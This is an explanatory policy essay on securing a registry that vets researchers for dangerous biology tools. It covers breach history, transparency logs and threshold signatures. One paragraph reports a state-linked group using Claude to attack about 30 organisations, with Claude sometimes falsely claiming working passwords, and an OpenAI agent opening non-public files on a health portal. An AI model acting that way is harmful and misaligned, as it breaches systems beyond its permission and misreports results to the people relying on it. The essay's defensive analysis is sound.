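To catch a corrupt reviewer, auditors need files they can re-examine. Those files are worth stealing, even though a thief could not use them to forge a credential.

### What a search would not reveal

Anyone can already find out who works on dangerous viruses. Scientists publish under their own names, universities list their staff, and many funders post their grants online. A foreign intelligence service could identify Teresa Quispe from her hantavirus papers within minutes.

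A researcher's papers describe work she finished a year or more ago, but a registry would show which restricted tools she can use today and for what project. It would also hold her passport scan and the name of the colleague who vouched for her. If the vetting body copied government background checks, it might have a record of her debts or medical history.

An adversary who wants to coerce a researcher could find thousands of names in the scientific literature, but a stolen registry would show which few people have the highest level of access. Any private weaknesses recorded in it would also suggest how to put pressure on them.

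An impersonator would care more about the documents. Quispe's passport scan and project description could make a false application in her name more convincing to a provider that does its own vetting.

A government could also use the registry to map another country's defensive research. If eleven people at one military laboratory had obtained access for work on the same virus in the same spring, that might show what their government was worried about, long before anyone published. A thief would need only names, dates and subjects, so this would work even if the registry had never collected passports.

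### The theft of 21.5 million background files

The best-documented theft from a vetting body happened at OPM, the US agency that had paid USIS for background investigations. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, thieves took background records containing the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the others were applicants' spouses or partners. Thieves also took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees, most of whom were also among the 21.5 million. OPM first counted 1.1 million people whose fingerprints were stolen, but later raised the figure to 5.6 million.

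The more detailed forms asked which foreigners an applicant knew, whether she had used illegal drugs, and whether she had been treated for mental illness. Some files also included findings from investigators' interviews with employers, friends and neighbors.

Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee spent a year investigating. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) gives their timeline:

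| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | Intruders got into OPM's network |
| March 2014 | OPM, having learned that they had taken manuals describing its systems, began logging traffic to and from the background-check system |
| May 2014 | An intruder installed malicious software, which OPM missed |
| July and August 2014 | Intruders copied the background files |
| December 2014 | They copied the 4.2 million personnel records |
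| March 2015 | They took the fingerprints, less than a month before OPM noticed |

OPM took about eight months to notice that the background files had been stolen, although it already knew that someone was interested in them. It had kept too few logs before March 2014 to show what else the intruders took, and the House staff concluded that the country will never know with complete certainty.

The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) called the theft preventable and said that OPM's leaders had failed to heed repeated recommendations from their inspector general. At the time, 99 percent of users needed only a password to log in. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, refused to support the staff report because he thought it played down the role of contractors. The intruders had used the login of a contractor, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion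 into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* identifies as KeyPoint, a company that carried out background checks. A registry would have the same exposure if universities or outside investigators could log in to its files, however well it protected its own staff's accounts.

### What became of the files

In June 2015 the US director of national intelligence called China the "leading suspect". China dismissed such claims as irresponsible and unscientific. More than ten years later, little is publicly known about how anyone used the files.

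The clearest known consequence of the OPM breach was that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution, according to HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*. Krebs on Security's *Congressional Report Slams OPM on Data Breach* (2016) explains that OPM held background checks on ordinary diplomats but not on CIA officers posing as diplomats, so an embassy employee missing from the stolen files might be a spy. Similarly, if a stolen biology registry showed that a country's leading poxvirus scientist had never applied for access, a foreign analyst might guess that she was using a government system instead.

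There is less evidence of ordinary crime. In 2018 the Justice Department announced that a Maryland woman had pleaded guilty to taking part in a loan fraud that used the identities of OPM victims. It then withdrew the suggestion that the identities came from OPM, and Lyngaas, in CyberScoop, quotes its apology for implying "a premature conclusion". People whose records were in the OPM files had probably had the same details stolen in other breaches, which makes it very difficult to trace any one fraud to its source.

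Blackmail may be less of a danger than it sounds. An analysis published by CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, found only one known spy case since the Second World War that involved blackmail, in which the spy was a US Marine at the Moscow embassy. It also argues that vetting can remove a blackmailer's leverage. If an applicant admits to past drug use and gets her clearance anyway, nobody can threaten her job by revealing it. That is a good argument about employers, but disclosure during vetting would not protect a researcher whose file contained something her family would not forgive or her government would prosecute. Successful blackmail also tends to stay hidden, so a count of known cases will be too low.

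The Congressional Research Service reported concerns that the intruders could also have altered personnel files or created false ones, though it knew of no evidence that they had. At a registry, altered or false files would give an adversary a way to get impostors approved.

The government's main remedy for victims of the OPM breach was identity protection, which Congress funded for at least ten years and which was due to end on September 30, 2026. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers spring to save ID theft services for OPM breach victims* reports that some Democrats want to extend the coverage for life, while OPM considers that too expensive for the number of claims. Claims could be low because little harm occurred, but they would also be low if an intelligence service had used the files often, since it has no reason to open a credit card in a victim's name.

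Some of the stolen data is also permanent. Fingerprints cannot be replaced, and Senator Warner's office (2025) noted that the government could not practicably issue millions of new Social Security numbers.

### Two leaks by spreadsheet

OPM's thieves were skilled and patient, but in two British cases officials released data by mistake, in spreadsheets that contained far more than they realized. The figures below come from the British defence secretary's July 2025 statement to Parliament, the UK's data protection regulator, and police estimates of their own costs, given to MPs.

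| | Afghans who applied for relocation to Britain | Police in Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| People listed | 18,714 applicants | 9,483 officers and staff |
| What the spreadsheet contained | Names, contact details and some information about relatives | Surnames, initials, ranks and workplaces |
| How it got out | An official emailed it in February 2022 | Police posted it online in August 2023 while answering a public-records request |
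| Time until the authorities reacted | 18 months | About three hours |
| Estimated cost | £850 million | Up to £240 million |

The Ministry of Defence learned of the Afghan leak only when someone posted part of the list on Facebook. The government then obtained a court order that banned anyone from reporting the leak or the order itself, and secretly began moving the people it thought were most at risk to Britain. The order, which lasted until July 2025, may have kept the Taliban from looking for the list, but it also left thousands of the people listed without warning.

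It is unclear how many people the Afghan leak harmed. A government review by Paul Rimmer, a retired intelligence official, concluded that the Taliban had already inherited plenty of information about their former enemies, and that being on the list was unlikely to be the reason for an attack. In a later survey that the charity Refugee Legal Support submitted to Parliament's Defence Committee, 49 of 231 affected people said the leak had led to the killing of a relative or colleague. The respondents knew about the deaths but could not know how the killers had chosen their victims.

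In Northern Ireland, the chief constable said he believed that dissident republicans, who have murdered police officers, had the leaked police list. No publicly confirmed attack appears to have depended on it. Gunmen had shot and seriously injured a senior detective, John Caldwell, less than six months before the leak, so they could find targets without the list. The clearer harm was to officers, some of whom told the regulator that they had lost sleep or paid for cameras at home. The regulator fined the police £750,000, far less than the cost of protecting and compensating officers.

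The estimates come to roughly £45,000 per Afghan applicant and £25,000 per police employee. Most researchers would face less danger than either group. But even at a tenth of the police figure, a leak of 9,000 researchers' files would cost about £23 million, several times the $4 million annual budget of the hypothetical registry described earlier. A vetting body with that budget could not pay this, so its founders would have to decide in advance who would cover the cost.

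### Are scientists targets?

States try to recruit scientists and steal their work. *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, calls foreign targeting of university research one of the main counterintelligence threats and describes China as the most active. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes Chinese recruitment programs, including one that began in 2006 and aimed to attract 1,000 foreign experts from the world's top 100 universities and research institutes, and the larger Thousand Talents Program, which followed in 2008. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the United States accused Iran in 2018 of hacking more than 144 American universities for their research.

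None of these campaigns needed a vetting registry. A recruiter can read publications and attend conferences, and most scientists will answer an email from a stranger who admires their work. A stolen registry would let the recruiter narrow the search to people with access to a particular tool.

Violence is rarer, but it happens. In May 2021 Jürgen Conings, a Belgian soldier already on a terrorism watchlist, took heavy weapons from his barracks and threatened Marc Van Ranst, a virologist well known for his advice on COVID-19. Police kept Van Ranst and his family in a safe house until searchers found Conings dead the following month. In a *Nature* survey that year, 15 percent of 321 scientists who had spoken publicly about the pandemic reported death threats. Scientists who had received threats were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may be lower.

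States have also killed scientists in weapons-related fields. Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 killed several nuclear scientists, and gunmen and bombers had killed others over the previous 15 years. Biologists do not seem to have faced a comparable campaign.

These attackers mostly chose people who were already prominent. A stolen registry would add more risk for researchers who have deliberately stayed out of the news, such as a technician who handles dangerous pathogens but has never given an interview. Her home address would be the most dangerous detail in her file, and a vetting body has little need for it.

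Some scientists worry more about the people entitled to see the records than about thieves. The interviewee who told Carter and Butchello that scientists might withhold identifying details was thinking of funding cuts and intimidation. A government could obtain a registry's files with a court order, and encryption would not protect them if the registry had to hand over the key. Scientists who avoided the registry for this reason would probably use openly available tools, which nobody monitors.

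### One store or many copies

With separate vetting, Quispe sends her passport to four providers, and poor security at any one of them could expose it. Suppose each provider has a 3 percent chance each year of losing its files, and a single registry would have the same chance. The chance that at least one of the four providers loses hers is 1 − 0.97^4, or about 11.5 percent. The registry would be the greater danger to her passport only if its own chance of a breach were above that figure, which is almost four times the chance for each provider.

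The comparison reverses for mapping. If 9,000 researchers each used two of five providers on average, a typical provider would hold files on 3,600 of them. Breaking into one provider would reveal 40 percent of the researchers, and an adversary who wanted everyone would have to break into all or nearly all of the providers. Breaking into the registry would reveal all 9,000. This is a reason to doubt that the chance of a break-in would be 3 percent in both cases, since a complete list would attract thieves who would not target a university group's protein-design tool.

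Neither design is this simple in practice. If several providers use the same company to check passports, a single break-in there could expose scans from all of them. Central stores also tend to spread across several sites. The intruders got OPM's personnel records from an Interior Department data center that hosted them.

The Pentagon's Defense Manpower Data Center is a more recent example. It oversees identity verification for holders of military ID cards and keeps records on more than 60 million people, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Database Breach Exposes Personal Information of More Than 3 Million* (2026). Between October 2025 and July 2026, unauthorized users accessed files on 2.76 million living people and 294,000 dead people. They exploited a flaw in a file-sharing system, and the personal data on the server was not encrypted, according to Help Net Security's *Pentagon breach exposes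 personal data of more than 3 million people* (2026). The center says it has no indication of misuse, but has not disclosed who the users were or whether they copied anything.

Layered vetting could be worse than either design if every provider kept its own copy of the evidence in addition to the registry's. A provider that accepts the credential doesn't need Quispe's passport, so this duplication is avoidable.

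### Intruders with AI help

AI could make small data stores less safe by reducing the work needed to attack many of them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. This account comes from the company whose product was misused, and outsiders have had little evidence to check it against.

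In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident means that a vetting body has to protect its files from software that explores websites, as well as from people trying to steal them. It is weak evidence about whether an agent could break into a well-defended registry.

A university group may have escaped attention so far because its few dozen files did not justify a week of a skilled intruder's time. If an AI agent can do most of that work for a few dollars, being unimportant no longer protects the group. A registry never had that protection, and it could afford to run similar agents on its own systems to look for flaws. Cheaper attacks therefore somewhat strengthen the case for pooling files in a registry, provided the registry fixes the flaws its agents find.

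AI also makes stolen files more useful. A team of analysts would once have needed months to search 9,000 project plans and reviewers' notes for signs of debt, resentment or an unusual skill. A language model could do it in an afternoon, although it would misjudge some individuals.

### Collecting less and deleting it sooner

A registry that keeps less data gives a thief less to steal. After the OPM theft, the House Oversight Committee recommended that agencies use Social Security numbers less. In *House Report Criticizes OPM Handling of Massive Data Breach Last Year* (2016), EPIC, a privacy group, urged the government to collect less personal information in general. But OPM now plans to gather detailed health-insurance claims on federal workers and their families and store them for 30 years, according to Wagner's *Lawmakers again raise alarm over OPM’s health records collection plan* (2026).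 Senate Democrats warned that this could expose those people to another breach.

A vetting body needs to see a good deal of evidence, but it can keep much less:

| What the reviewer sees | What the registry could keep |
|---|---|
| Passport | The result of the check, and a code for recognizing the same passport |
| Employment contract | The employer's name and the date someone confirmed the job |
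| Project plan and grant paperwork | The level of access approved |
| Notes of a call to a colleague | The date of the call and whether the colleague confirmed the project |
| Home address | Nothing |

To recognize a refused applicant who came back with a new employer, the registry could store a code computed from his passport number and a secret key. The same passport would always produce the same code. An ordinary hash of the number, computed without a key, would be much weaker, because a thief's computer could try every possible nine-digit number in seconds and find the match. If the key were stored on a separate system, a thief who took only the registry could not run that test. The code would miss an applicant who returned with a different passport. Storing everyone's fingerprints would help catch him, but a thief could then steal the fingerprints, which people cannot replace.

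Suppose a registry handles 9,000 applications a year. A thief could eventually copy 90,000 sets of original documents if the registry keeps them for ten years, but only about 2,200 if it deletes them after 90 days. Deletion would not protect documents that arrive during an intrusion. An intruder who stayed for nine months, about as long as the Pentagon's file-sharing system was exposed, could copy those too and would leave with about 9,000 sets. Quick detection would still matter, as would logs of the kind OPM did not keep before 2014.

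Deleting evidence has drawbacks. The three auditors would have only the 90 days to re-examine every approval, which they could manage if they worked steadily. A successor to a failed registry would inherit decisions it could no longer check. If a vetted researcher later turned out to be dangerous, investigators would have less evidence. For the few people with access to the most dangerous tools, it may be worth keeping an encrypted copy of the documents on a computer with no network connection.

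The hardest choice is whether to collect records of private weaknesses. Reading Bruce Ivins's psychiatric records might have kept him away from anthrax, but if a registry collected such records from 9,000 scientists, anyone who stole them could use them for coercion. A reviewer could instead read each record at the clinic and write down only whether it raised a concern. Even that note would be damaging if it leaked, so a registry should ask for such records only when the access is dangerous enough to justify it, and probably not for access to a chatbot.

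Deleting passports and project plans would do little to prevent mapping, because the registry still needs a record of who has been approved, at what level, and where they work. It could replace names with pseudonyms in anything it shares, including a public log of credentials, which would otherwise reveal the names without a theft. It could also delete its record of what each researcher studies once the reviewer has decided. To monitor Quispe's use of its model, the provider would still need to know that she studies hantaviruses.

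## Whether public logs would expose wrongly issued credentials

Outsiders have a harder time noticing a wrongly issued credential when a registry reveals less about the researchers it has approved. The web has taken the opposite approach since DigiNotar's collapse. Issuers whose certificates work in the major browsers now publish them in transparency logs, which are public records that nobody can alter or shorten without leaving evidence. This system, called Certificate Transparency, gives a website's real owner a chance to discover a false certificate, though it doesn't stop an issuer from signing one.

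### How a certificate gets into a log

Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the procedure. When a bank orders a certificate, it works like this:

1. The issuer checks that the bank controls its website, then sends a signed draft of the certificate to a log. The draft is binding, so signing a false draft is as serious as signing a false certificate.
2. The log's operator immediately returns a signed receipt. This is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
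3. The issuer puts the receipt into the finished certificate and gives it to the bank.
4. A customer's browser verifies both the issuer's signature and the receipt. If the receipt is missing, the browser rejects the certificate.
5. The bank, or a service it hires, reads the new entries and looks for certificates in the bank's name that it did not order.

Major browsers require receipts from at least two log operators, according to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026). The browsers still use the 2013 procedure, although *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) formally replaced it.

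The fourth step gives issuers a reason to take part. An intruder who controls an issuer's signing key must either publish the forged certificate in a log, where the bank can see it, or use one that browsers reject. The fifth step is voluntary. Laurie and colleagues state that logs don't detect false certificates, so someone else has to check the logs for them.

### Proving that an entry is there

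A log would be little use if its operator could delete an entry unnoticed. The operator therefore arranges the entries in a hash tree, which makes deletions detectable. A hash is a 32-byte fingerprint calculated from any file by a standard formula. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

Suppose a log holds eight certificates. The operator's software hashes each one, then hashes the eight results in pairs, which leaves four. It pairs those to get two, and pairs those to get a single hash, the root. At every step,

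parent hash = H(left hash followed by right hash)

where H is the hash formula. A change to any certificate would change every hash above it, including the root. By signing and publishing the root, the operator commits itself to all eight certificates.

To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: the fourth certificate's, the one for the first pair, and the one for the last four. Anyone who has the third certificate can combine its hash with these, in order, and check whether the result matches the signed root, without needing the other seven certificates.

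The proof that an entry is in the log grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. One million is slightly less than 2^20, so the proof for a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. For a log of 9,000 researcher credentials, it would take 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

A similar proof shows that nobody has removed anything. If the log held four certificates on Monday and eight on Tuesday, Monday's root should be the hash of the left half of Tuesday's tree. The operator supplies the hash covering the four new certificates, and a checker combines it with Monday's root. If that gives Tuesday's root, the first four certificates are still there, unchanged and in the same order. For a log of a million entries, this takes at most 21 hashes.

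A dishonest operator could still show one tree to the bank and a different one to everyone else, which people can catch by comparing signed roots. The operator could also give out a receipt and never add the entry. To catch that, someone who has seen the certificate must ask for proof that it is in the log. Treitz found that none of the major browsers whose policies are public does this, partly because the request would tell the log's operator which websites a person visits. Chrome instead audits a random sample of certificates, using reports from users who have opted in. Treitz concludes from a formal analysis that the basic system depends on an honest log, and that auditing like Chrome's can remove this dependence but comparing roots alone cannot.

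AI companies and DNA companies could make this check much more easily than browsers can. A provider that kept a copy of the registry's list of fingerprints, as proposed earlier, could look up each credential without telling anyone whom it was checking.

Somebody outside the registry would also have to keep the old roots. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes the same need in a system for screening the biological designs of AI agents. The system links its audit records with hashes, but one administrator controls both the records and the program that verifies them. That administrator could rewrite the records from any point and recalculate every later hash. To detect this, a second party must hold a copy of the latest hash, and the current release doesn't provide for that.

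### What the logs caught

On September 14, 2015, a Symantec subsidiary signed a draft certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found it in the public logs. Chrome had begun requiring log entries for that type of certificate in January.

Symantec investigated and said it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the five organizations whose names it used. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google's staff then found several more questionable certificates using the logs and "a few minutes of work". A second audit by Symantec found another 164, according to techpartner.news' *Google tells off Symantec for mishandling digital certs*. Without the logs, outsiders would have had little reason to doubt Symantec's first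 count.

However, Google was unusually well equipped to monitor the logs. It ran some of them, employed the engineers who had designed them, and made a browser it could use to punish Symantec. Most organizations named in a certificate have none of these advantages, and even an organization that has them can miss a false entry for more than a year.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The internet company Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. The Croatian issuer Fina signed twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

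Fina said it had entered the wrong addresses while testing its systems. It revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour, possibly as part of the tests. The other seven remained valid for between 9 and 102 days. To impersonate Cloudflare's service, an attacker would have needed one of them and its private key, and would have had to intercept the traffic of someone whose device trusted Fina. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, though it had no reliable way to detect some kinds of interception.

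All twelve certificates were in the public logs, and three were still valid when somebody posted about the problem on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The post appeared on September 1, 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first of the twelve. Two people or groups then reported the problem to Cloudflare through its program for security flaws, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged both reports. A message to a public mailing list reached the right team on September 3, and Cloudflare replied 34 minutes later. Fina had revoked all the certificates by the next morning.

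Cloudflare should have seen the certificates first, because it runs logs and offers customers a service that watches them. "We failed three times," it wrote. Its alert system ignored certificates for numerical addresses. It could not adequately filter out the huge number of legitimate certificates issued in its name, so staff could not keep up. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its own domains. Customers had the same problem. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* explains that routine renewals were filling the alerts it sends for more than 650,000 customer domains.

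Someone without inside knowledge of Cloudflare could also have seen that something was wrong. Most of the other website names on the certificates were unregistered, so Fina could not have confirmed that anyone controlled them.

Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Browsers require log receipts, but most programs that use lookup services like 1.1.1.1 don't, so the certificates would still have worked in those programs if Fina had left them out of the logs. A log of researcher credentials would have the same gap if even one provider accepted unlogged credentials, because a forger would use that provider.

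### Who would recognise a false researcher

A log can prove that its operator cheated, but it can't prove that a certificate in it is false, as *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) points out. That usually depends on what the person or organization named in the certificate knows. For researchers, it would depend on the kind of false entry:

| Entry in the log | Who could recognise the problem |
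|---|---|
| Teresa Quispe, who never applied | Quispe or her institute |
| An invented employee of her institute | Her institute |
| An employee of an invented institute | Anyone who looks the institute up |
| An outsider whom her institute's own officer falsely confirmed | Another employee of the institute |
| A real employee who lied about a project | Nobody, from the entry alone |

Quispe has the strongest motive to look for a false entry in her own name, but she is busy with her hantavirus research and may not know the registry exists. Providers can read the whole log and could spot an invented institute or a sudden rush of new entries, but they can't know whether an institute in Arequipa hired a technician last month.

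The institution should therefore be the main watcher, and the notices should go to someone other than the officer who vouches for applicants. The work would be light. The Federal Select Agent Program has 8,902 approved people and 230 registered institutions, or about 39 people per institution. If each person's credential lasted a year, the average institution would see about three entries a month.

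Cloudflare's problem with noise could recur if the registry replaced its signing key every three months and reissued every credential. An institution would then get about 13 entries a month, nearly all of them routine, and the person reading them might stop after a year. Software could hide the routine entries and send an alert only when an entry adds a person, raises someone's level of access, or ties a credential to a new device. The new device matters because a forger using Quispe's name would want the credential to work on his own computer.

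Researchers can also wait longer than website owners, who want certificates at once. To avoid delaying them, browsers accept a receipt before the certificate appears in the log, so a false certificate can work for up to a day before anyone can see it. A scientist who has already waited two weeks for approval can wait three more days. Providers could refuse a new credential until it had been in the log for three days, so the institution could object before anyone used it.

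This would not protect an institution that never opened the notice. Providers could test whether institutions read their notices by occasionally having the registry log an invented employee, with a credential that no provider would accept, and counting how many institutions complained. An institute too small to monitor the log could ask a health ministry or a partner university to do so.

The log is mainly useful against people who bypass the reviewers altogether, and does much less about mistaken approvals. Suppose a virologist at Quispe's institute convinces the reviewer that he is working on a vaccine but plans something else. The institute would see a familiar name with the level of access it expected. Bruce Ivins's entry would have looked correct to everyone at Fort Detrick. If a reviewer took bribes, the log could expose some of the people who lied about where they worked, but not those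 who told the truth about their jobs.

### Strangers read logs too

*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) reports an experiment on who reads the web's public certificate logs. The researchers created 11 website names that outsiders could learn only from the logs. The first lookup of each name came 73 to 197 seconds after it appeared there. Someone, probably with bad intentions, then used one machine to check the researchers' computers for 30 different ways of connecting.

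Most of these readers were automated, and some were probably security companies. But anyone could just as easily watch a public log of researchers and send a newly approved scientist a convincing email posing as the registry before the real registry contacted her. Even without such phishing, a log of names, institutions and access levels would reveal who does sensitive research and where, information a thief would otherwise have to steal.

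The entries would also be permanent. *SoK* (2023), a survey of systems based on transparency logs, notes that Certificate Transparency has no mechanism for removing sensitive information. Deleting an entry would break the log's proofs, so a scientist who gave up pathogen research in 2027 would still be listed in 2037.

Logging hashes instead of names would not reliably hide who has been approved, because an adversary can guess the inputs. The entry for Quispe would be a hash of her name, institute and level of access, which looks like random digits. An adversary could collect the names and institutions of, say, 200,000 authors of biology papers, pair each with four possible levels, and hash all 800,000 combinations. An ordinary laptop could compute the hashes in well under a minute, and every match with the log would identify an approved researcher.

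Guessing fails if the hash also covers something unpredictable. The fingerprints in the providers' list would also cover the issuer's signature, which an outsider can't work out from Quispe's name. A log of these fingerprints could safely be public.

But it would also hide a forgery from Quispe. She can calculate the fingerprint of her own credential because she has a copy. If someone forged another one in her name, she would never have seen its signature, so she could not recognise its fingerprint in the log. A provider would find the fingerprint there and accept the forged credential. This kind of log stops an intruder who has the signing key only if the intruder can't also add entries.

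### Looking up one entry at a time

Messaging companies have a similar problem. An app that encrypts messages has to look up the recipient's public key in the company's directory, and a company that swapped in a false key could read the messages. Publishing the directory would let users check their own keys, but it would also reveal who the users are. *CONIKS*, an early design for key transparency, tries to let users detect false keys without revealing who the users are.

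*CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a system in which the company signs and publishes only the root of the tree. The company uses a secret key to calculate each user's position in the tree from the username, and each username has exactly one correct position. Outsiders can't calculate positions, so they can't test guessed usernames by themselves. When the company reveals a user's position, it must supply a proof that the position is correct, which anyone can verify with the company's public key.

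A registry could file researchers the same way. Before accepting a credential in Quispe's name, a provider would require proof that it was at her position in the tree. A forger would have to put the false credential there, and she would find it the next time she looked. If she had never applied, the registry would have to prove that her position was empty.

Quispe and the provider also need to know they are seeing the same tree, since a dishonest registry could show her one without the wrongly issued credential. Each signed root contains the hash of the previous one, so a registry that showed two versions would have to keep them separate forever. Anyone who obtained one root from each version could prove the deception. In *CONIKS*, companies check one another's roots, and users' software compares what different companies have seen.

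A public log for a registry of 9,000 people would require very little bandwidth or computation. Melara and colleagues calculated that a user's software would download about 17.6 kilobytes a day to monitor the user's entry, even if the company had billions of users. Their prototype took 2.6 seconds to add 1,000 entries to a directory of 10 million users.

*CONIKS* lets anybody who knows a username look it up, because people find each other's keys that way. It relies on limits to the number of lookups, but at 1,000 a day, an adversary could test 200,000 authors in 200 days. A registry for researchers would have to answer only the researcher herself, her institution, and a provider to which she had presented the credential.

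The log should also group people by institution. If a forger invented a technician named Ricardo Flores at Quispe's institute, nobody there would know to look him up. If the log kept all the institute's entries in one place, the institute's safety officer could retrieve the full list and see that Flores was not on the staff.

If people could read only their own entries, a registry would lose the help of outsiders. Google found more of Symantec's false certificates by searching entries that named other organizations. Outsiders also raised the alarm about Fina's certificates, which Cloudflare's own alerts did not flag. Nobody would check the entries of an invented institute, because it has no safety officer to do so and outsiders could not see them.

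Some disputes would also be hard to settle. Melara and colleagues concede that under their default settings, a user who finds a false key can't prove to others that it is false, because the company can claim that she requested the change. Their stricter setting requires her old key to sign any new one, but a user who loses the old key can't regain control of her username. Quispe could likewise say that she never applied, and the registry could say that she did. An entry signed by both her institute and the registry would help show who was right.

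The best arrangement is probably to give different people different levels of access. Anyone could read the signed roots, institutions could read their own lists, and providers could hold fingerprints without names. The providers' auditors could read everything, but only on the registry's premises, so that there would be no second copy to steal. They would look for invented institutes that no one else could see. The public could verify that everyone was looking at the same list, but would have to trust a handful of auditors about who was on it. That is much weaker than the scrutiny websites get, but it seems better than publishing the names.

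### RAND's proposal for logging designs

None of these logs would show what an approved researcher does. In June 2026, Berke and colleagues at RAND proposed recording the biological design work. A company that receives a DNA order can't easily tell whether the customer designed the sequence for a safe purpose, and ordinary paperwork is easy to change. Under the proposal, design tools would create a standard record of how a user produced each sequence and sign it with a key tied to specific hardware. Hashes would link the records, and an append-only log would make later changes detectable.

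NTI (2025) had already proposed sending information about a design's origin, editing history and intended use along with DNA orders. It was concerned that AI tools can design sequences unlike any known pathogen, which screening by comparison with known sequences may miss. RAND mainly adds a way to make such records hard to falsify afterwards.

A design log could reveal a genuine employee with a dishonest project, whom a credential log would miss. If someone got approval for a poultry vaccine and then spent a month on a different virus, the log would show that work, provided he used a participating tool. But the technology protects a record only after the tool has created it, so if he enters a false purpose, the log will preserve it unchanged.

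The records would also be more sensitive than a list of names, because they could contain a company's unpublished drug candidates or, in the worst case, a dangerous design. The public could not read them, so the proposal has a more severe form of the same conflict between secrecy and outside scrutiny.

Berke and colleagues consider the technical parts mature. They worry that governance is missing, that the requirement would burden some researchers more than others, and that institutions have limited capacity to review the records and act on them. Quispe's institute might struggle to buy and maintain the signing hardware, which a large drug company could easily afford.

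Limited review capacity could be a bigger problem here than it was for Cloudflare. If 9,000 researchers each produced 50 records a year, reading all 450,000 at ten minutes each would take about 43 full-time reviewers, whereas one or two people could follow every new credential. RAND suggests that groups of DNA companies start with a voluntary trial. Those companies could ask for a design record only when an order worried them, and leave the rest unread unless something went wrong.

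## Requiring several approvers for the highest tier

A log reveals a forged credential only after someone has signed it. To stop a forgery before that point, a registry could use threshold approval, which makes a credential valid only if a minimum number of designated approvers agree, such as three of five.

Approvers can share the decision, the signing, or both. In a joint decision, several people read the application and vote on it. In joint signing, each person holds part of the power to use the signing key, so nobody can create a credential alone. A registry could easily have one without the other. If five experts vote and a clerk then signs the result, an intruder who takes over the clerk's computer can bypass the vote, much as DigiNotar's intruder bypassed its two-person rule. If five people share the key but sign whatever a single reviewer sends them, an impostor needs to deceive only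 that reviewer.

### Splitting a key into points on a line

Giving every approver a copy of the key would let any of them misuse it. Cutting the key into five pieces would stop that, but losing one piece would make the key useless. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Shamir showed how to split a secret so that any group of a chosen number of pieces can recover it, and one fewer reveals nothing.

The simplest case uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The registry picks a slope at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. It gives three approvers one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can find the secret by drawing the line through their points and seeing where it crosses the axis. A single approver can't, because a line through (1, 10) could cross the axis at 0, 7, 9 or anywhere else.

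To require three of five approvers, the registry uses the curve y = secret + ax + bx², with random a and b, and gives each approver one point on it. Any three points determine the curve, and therefore the secret, but two do not. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number. With that arithmetic, a thief who has two points still finds every possible secret equally likely, however fast their computer is.

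The approvers can also replace their points with points on a new curve that hides the same secret. A thief who stole two of the old points and later one of the new ones could not combine the three to recover the secret.

In Shamir's example, any three of a company's executives can sign a check by inserting their cards into a machine, which assembles the signing key, signs the check and destroys the key. The machine briefly holds the whole key, so an intruder who had tampered with it could keep a copy and sign later checks without the executives.

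### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature avoids that moment. Each approver uses a piece of the key to calculate part of a signature, and a computer combines the parts.

With the line above, the first and third approvers could recover the secret as 1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 16, or 15 − 8, which is 7. The weights 1.5 and −0.5 depend only on which approvers take part. In the type of signature that this method uses, called a Schnorr signature, the signer calculates

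signature number = one-time secret + c × key

where c is a number that depends on the statement being signed. Suppose c is 2. The first approver picks a one-time secret of 4 and sends 4 + 2 × 15, or 34. The third picks 9 and sends 9 + 2 × (−8), or −7. The total is 27. Someone who had the whole key and a one-time secret of 13 would have got the same number, since 13 + 2 × 7 is 27. But nobody has seen the key, and the one-time secrets hide each approver's point.

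*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies how several approvers can safely sign a statement together. Anyone can implement the published specification, though it is not a formal internet standard. In the first round, each approver picks two one-time secrets and sends matching public values to a coordinator, the computer that runs the process. In the second, the coordinator sends out the statement and everyone's public values, and each approver returns part of the signature. The second one-time secret blocks a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes.

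Providers verify the resulting signature with a single public key, as they would an ordinary one. The signature doesn't show which three people approved, so the registry would have to record that separately for its auditors.

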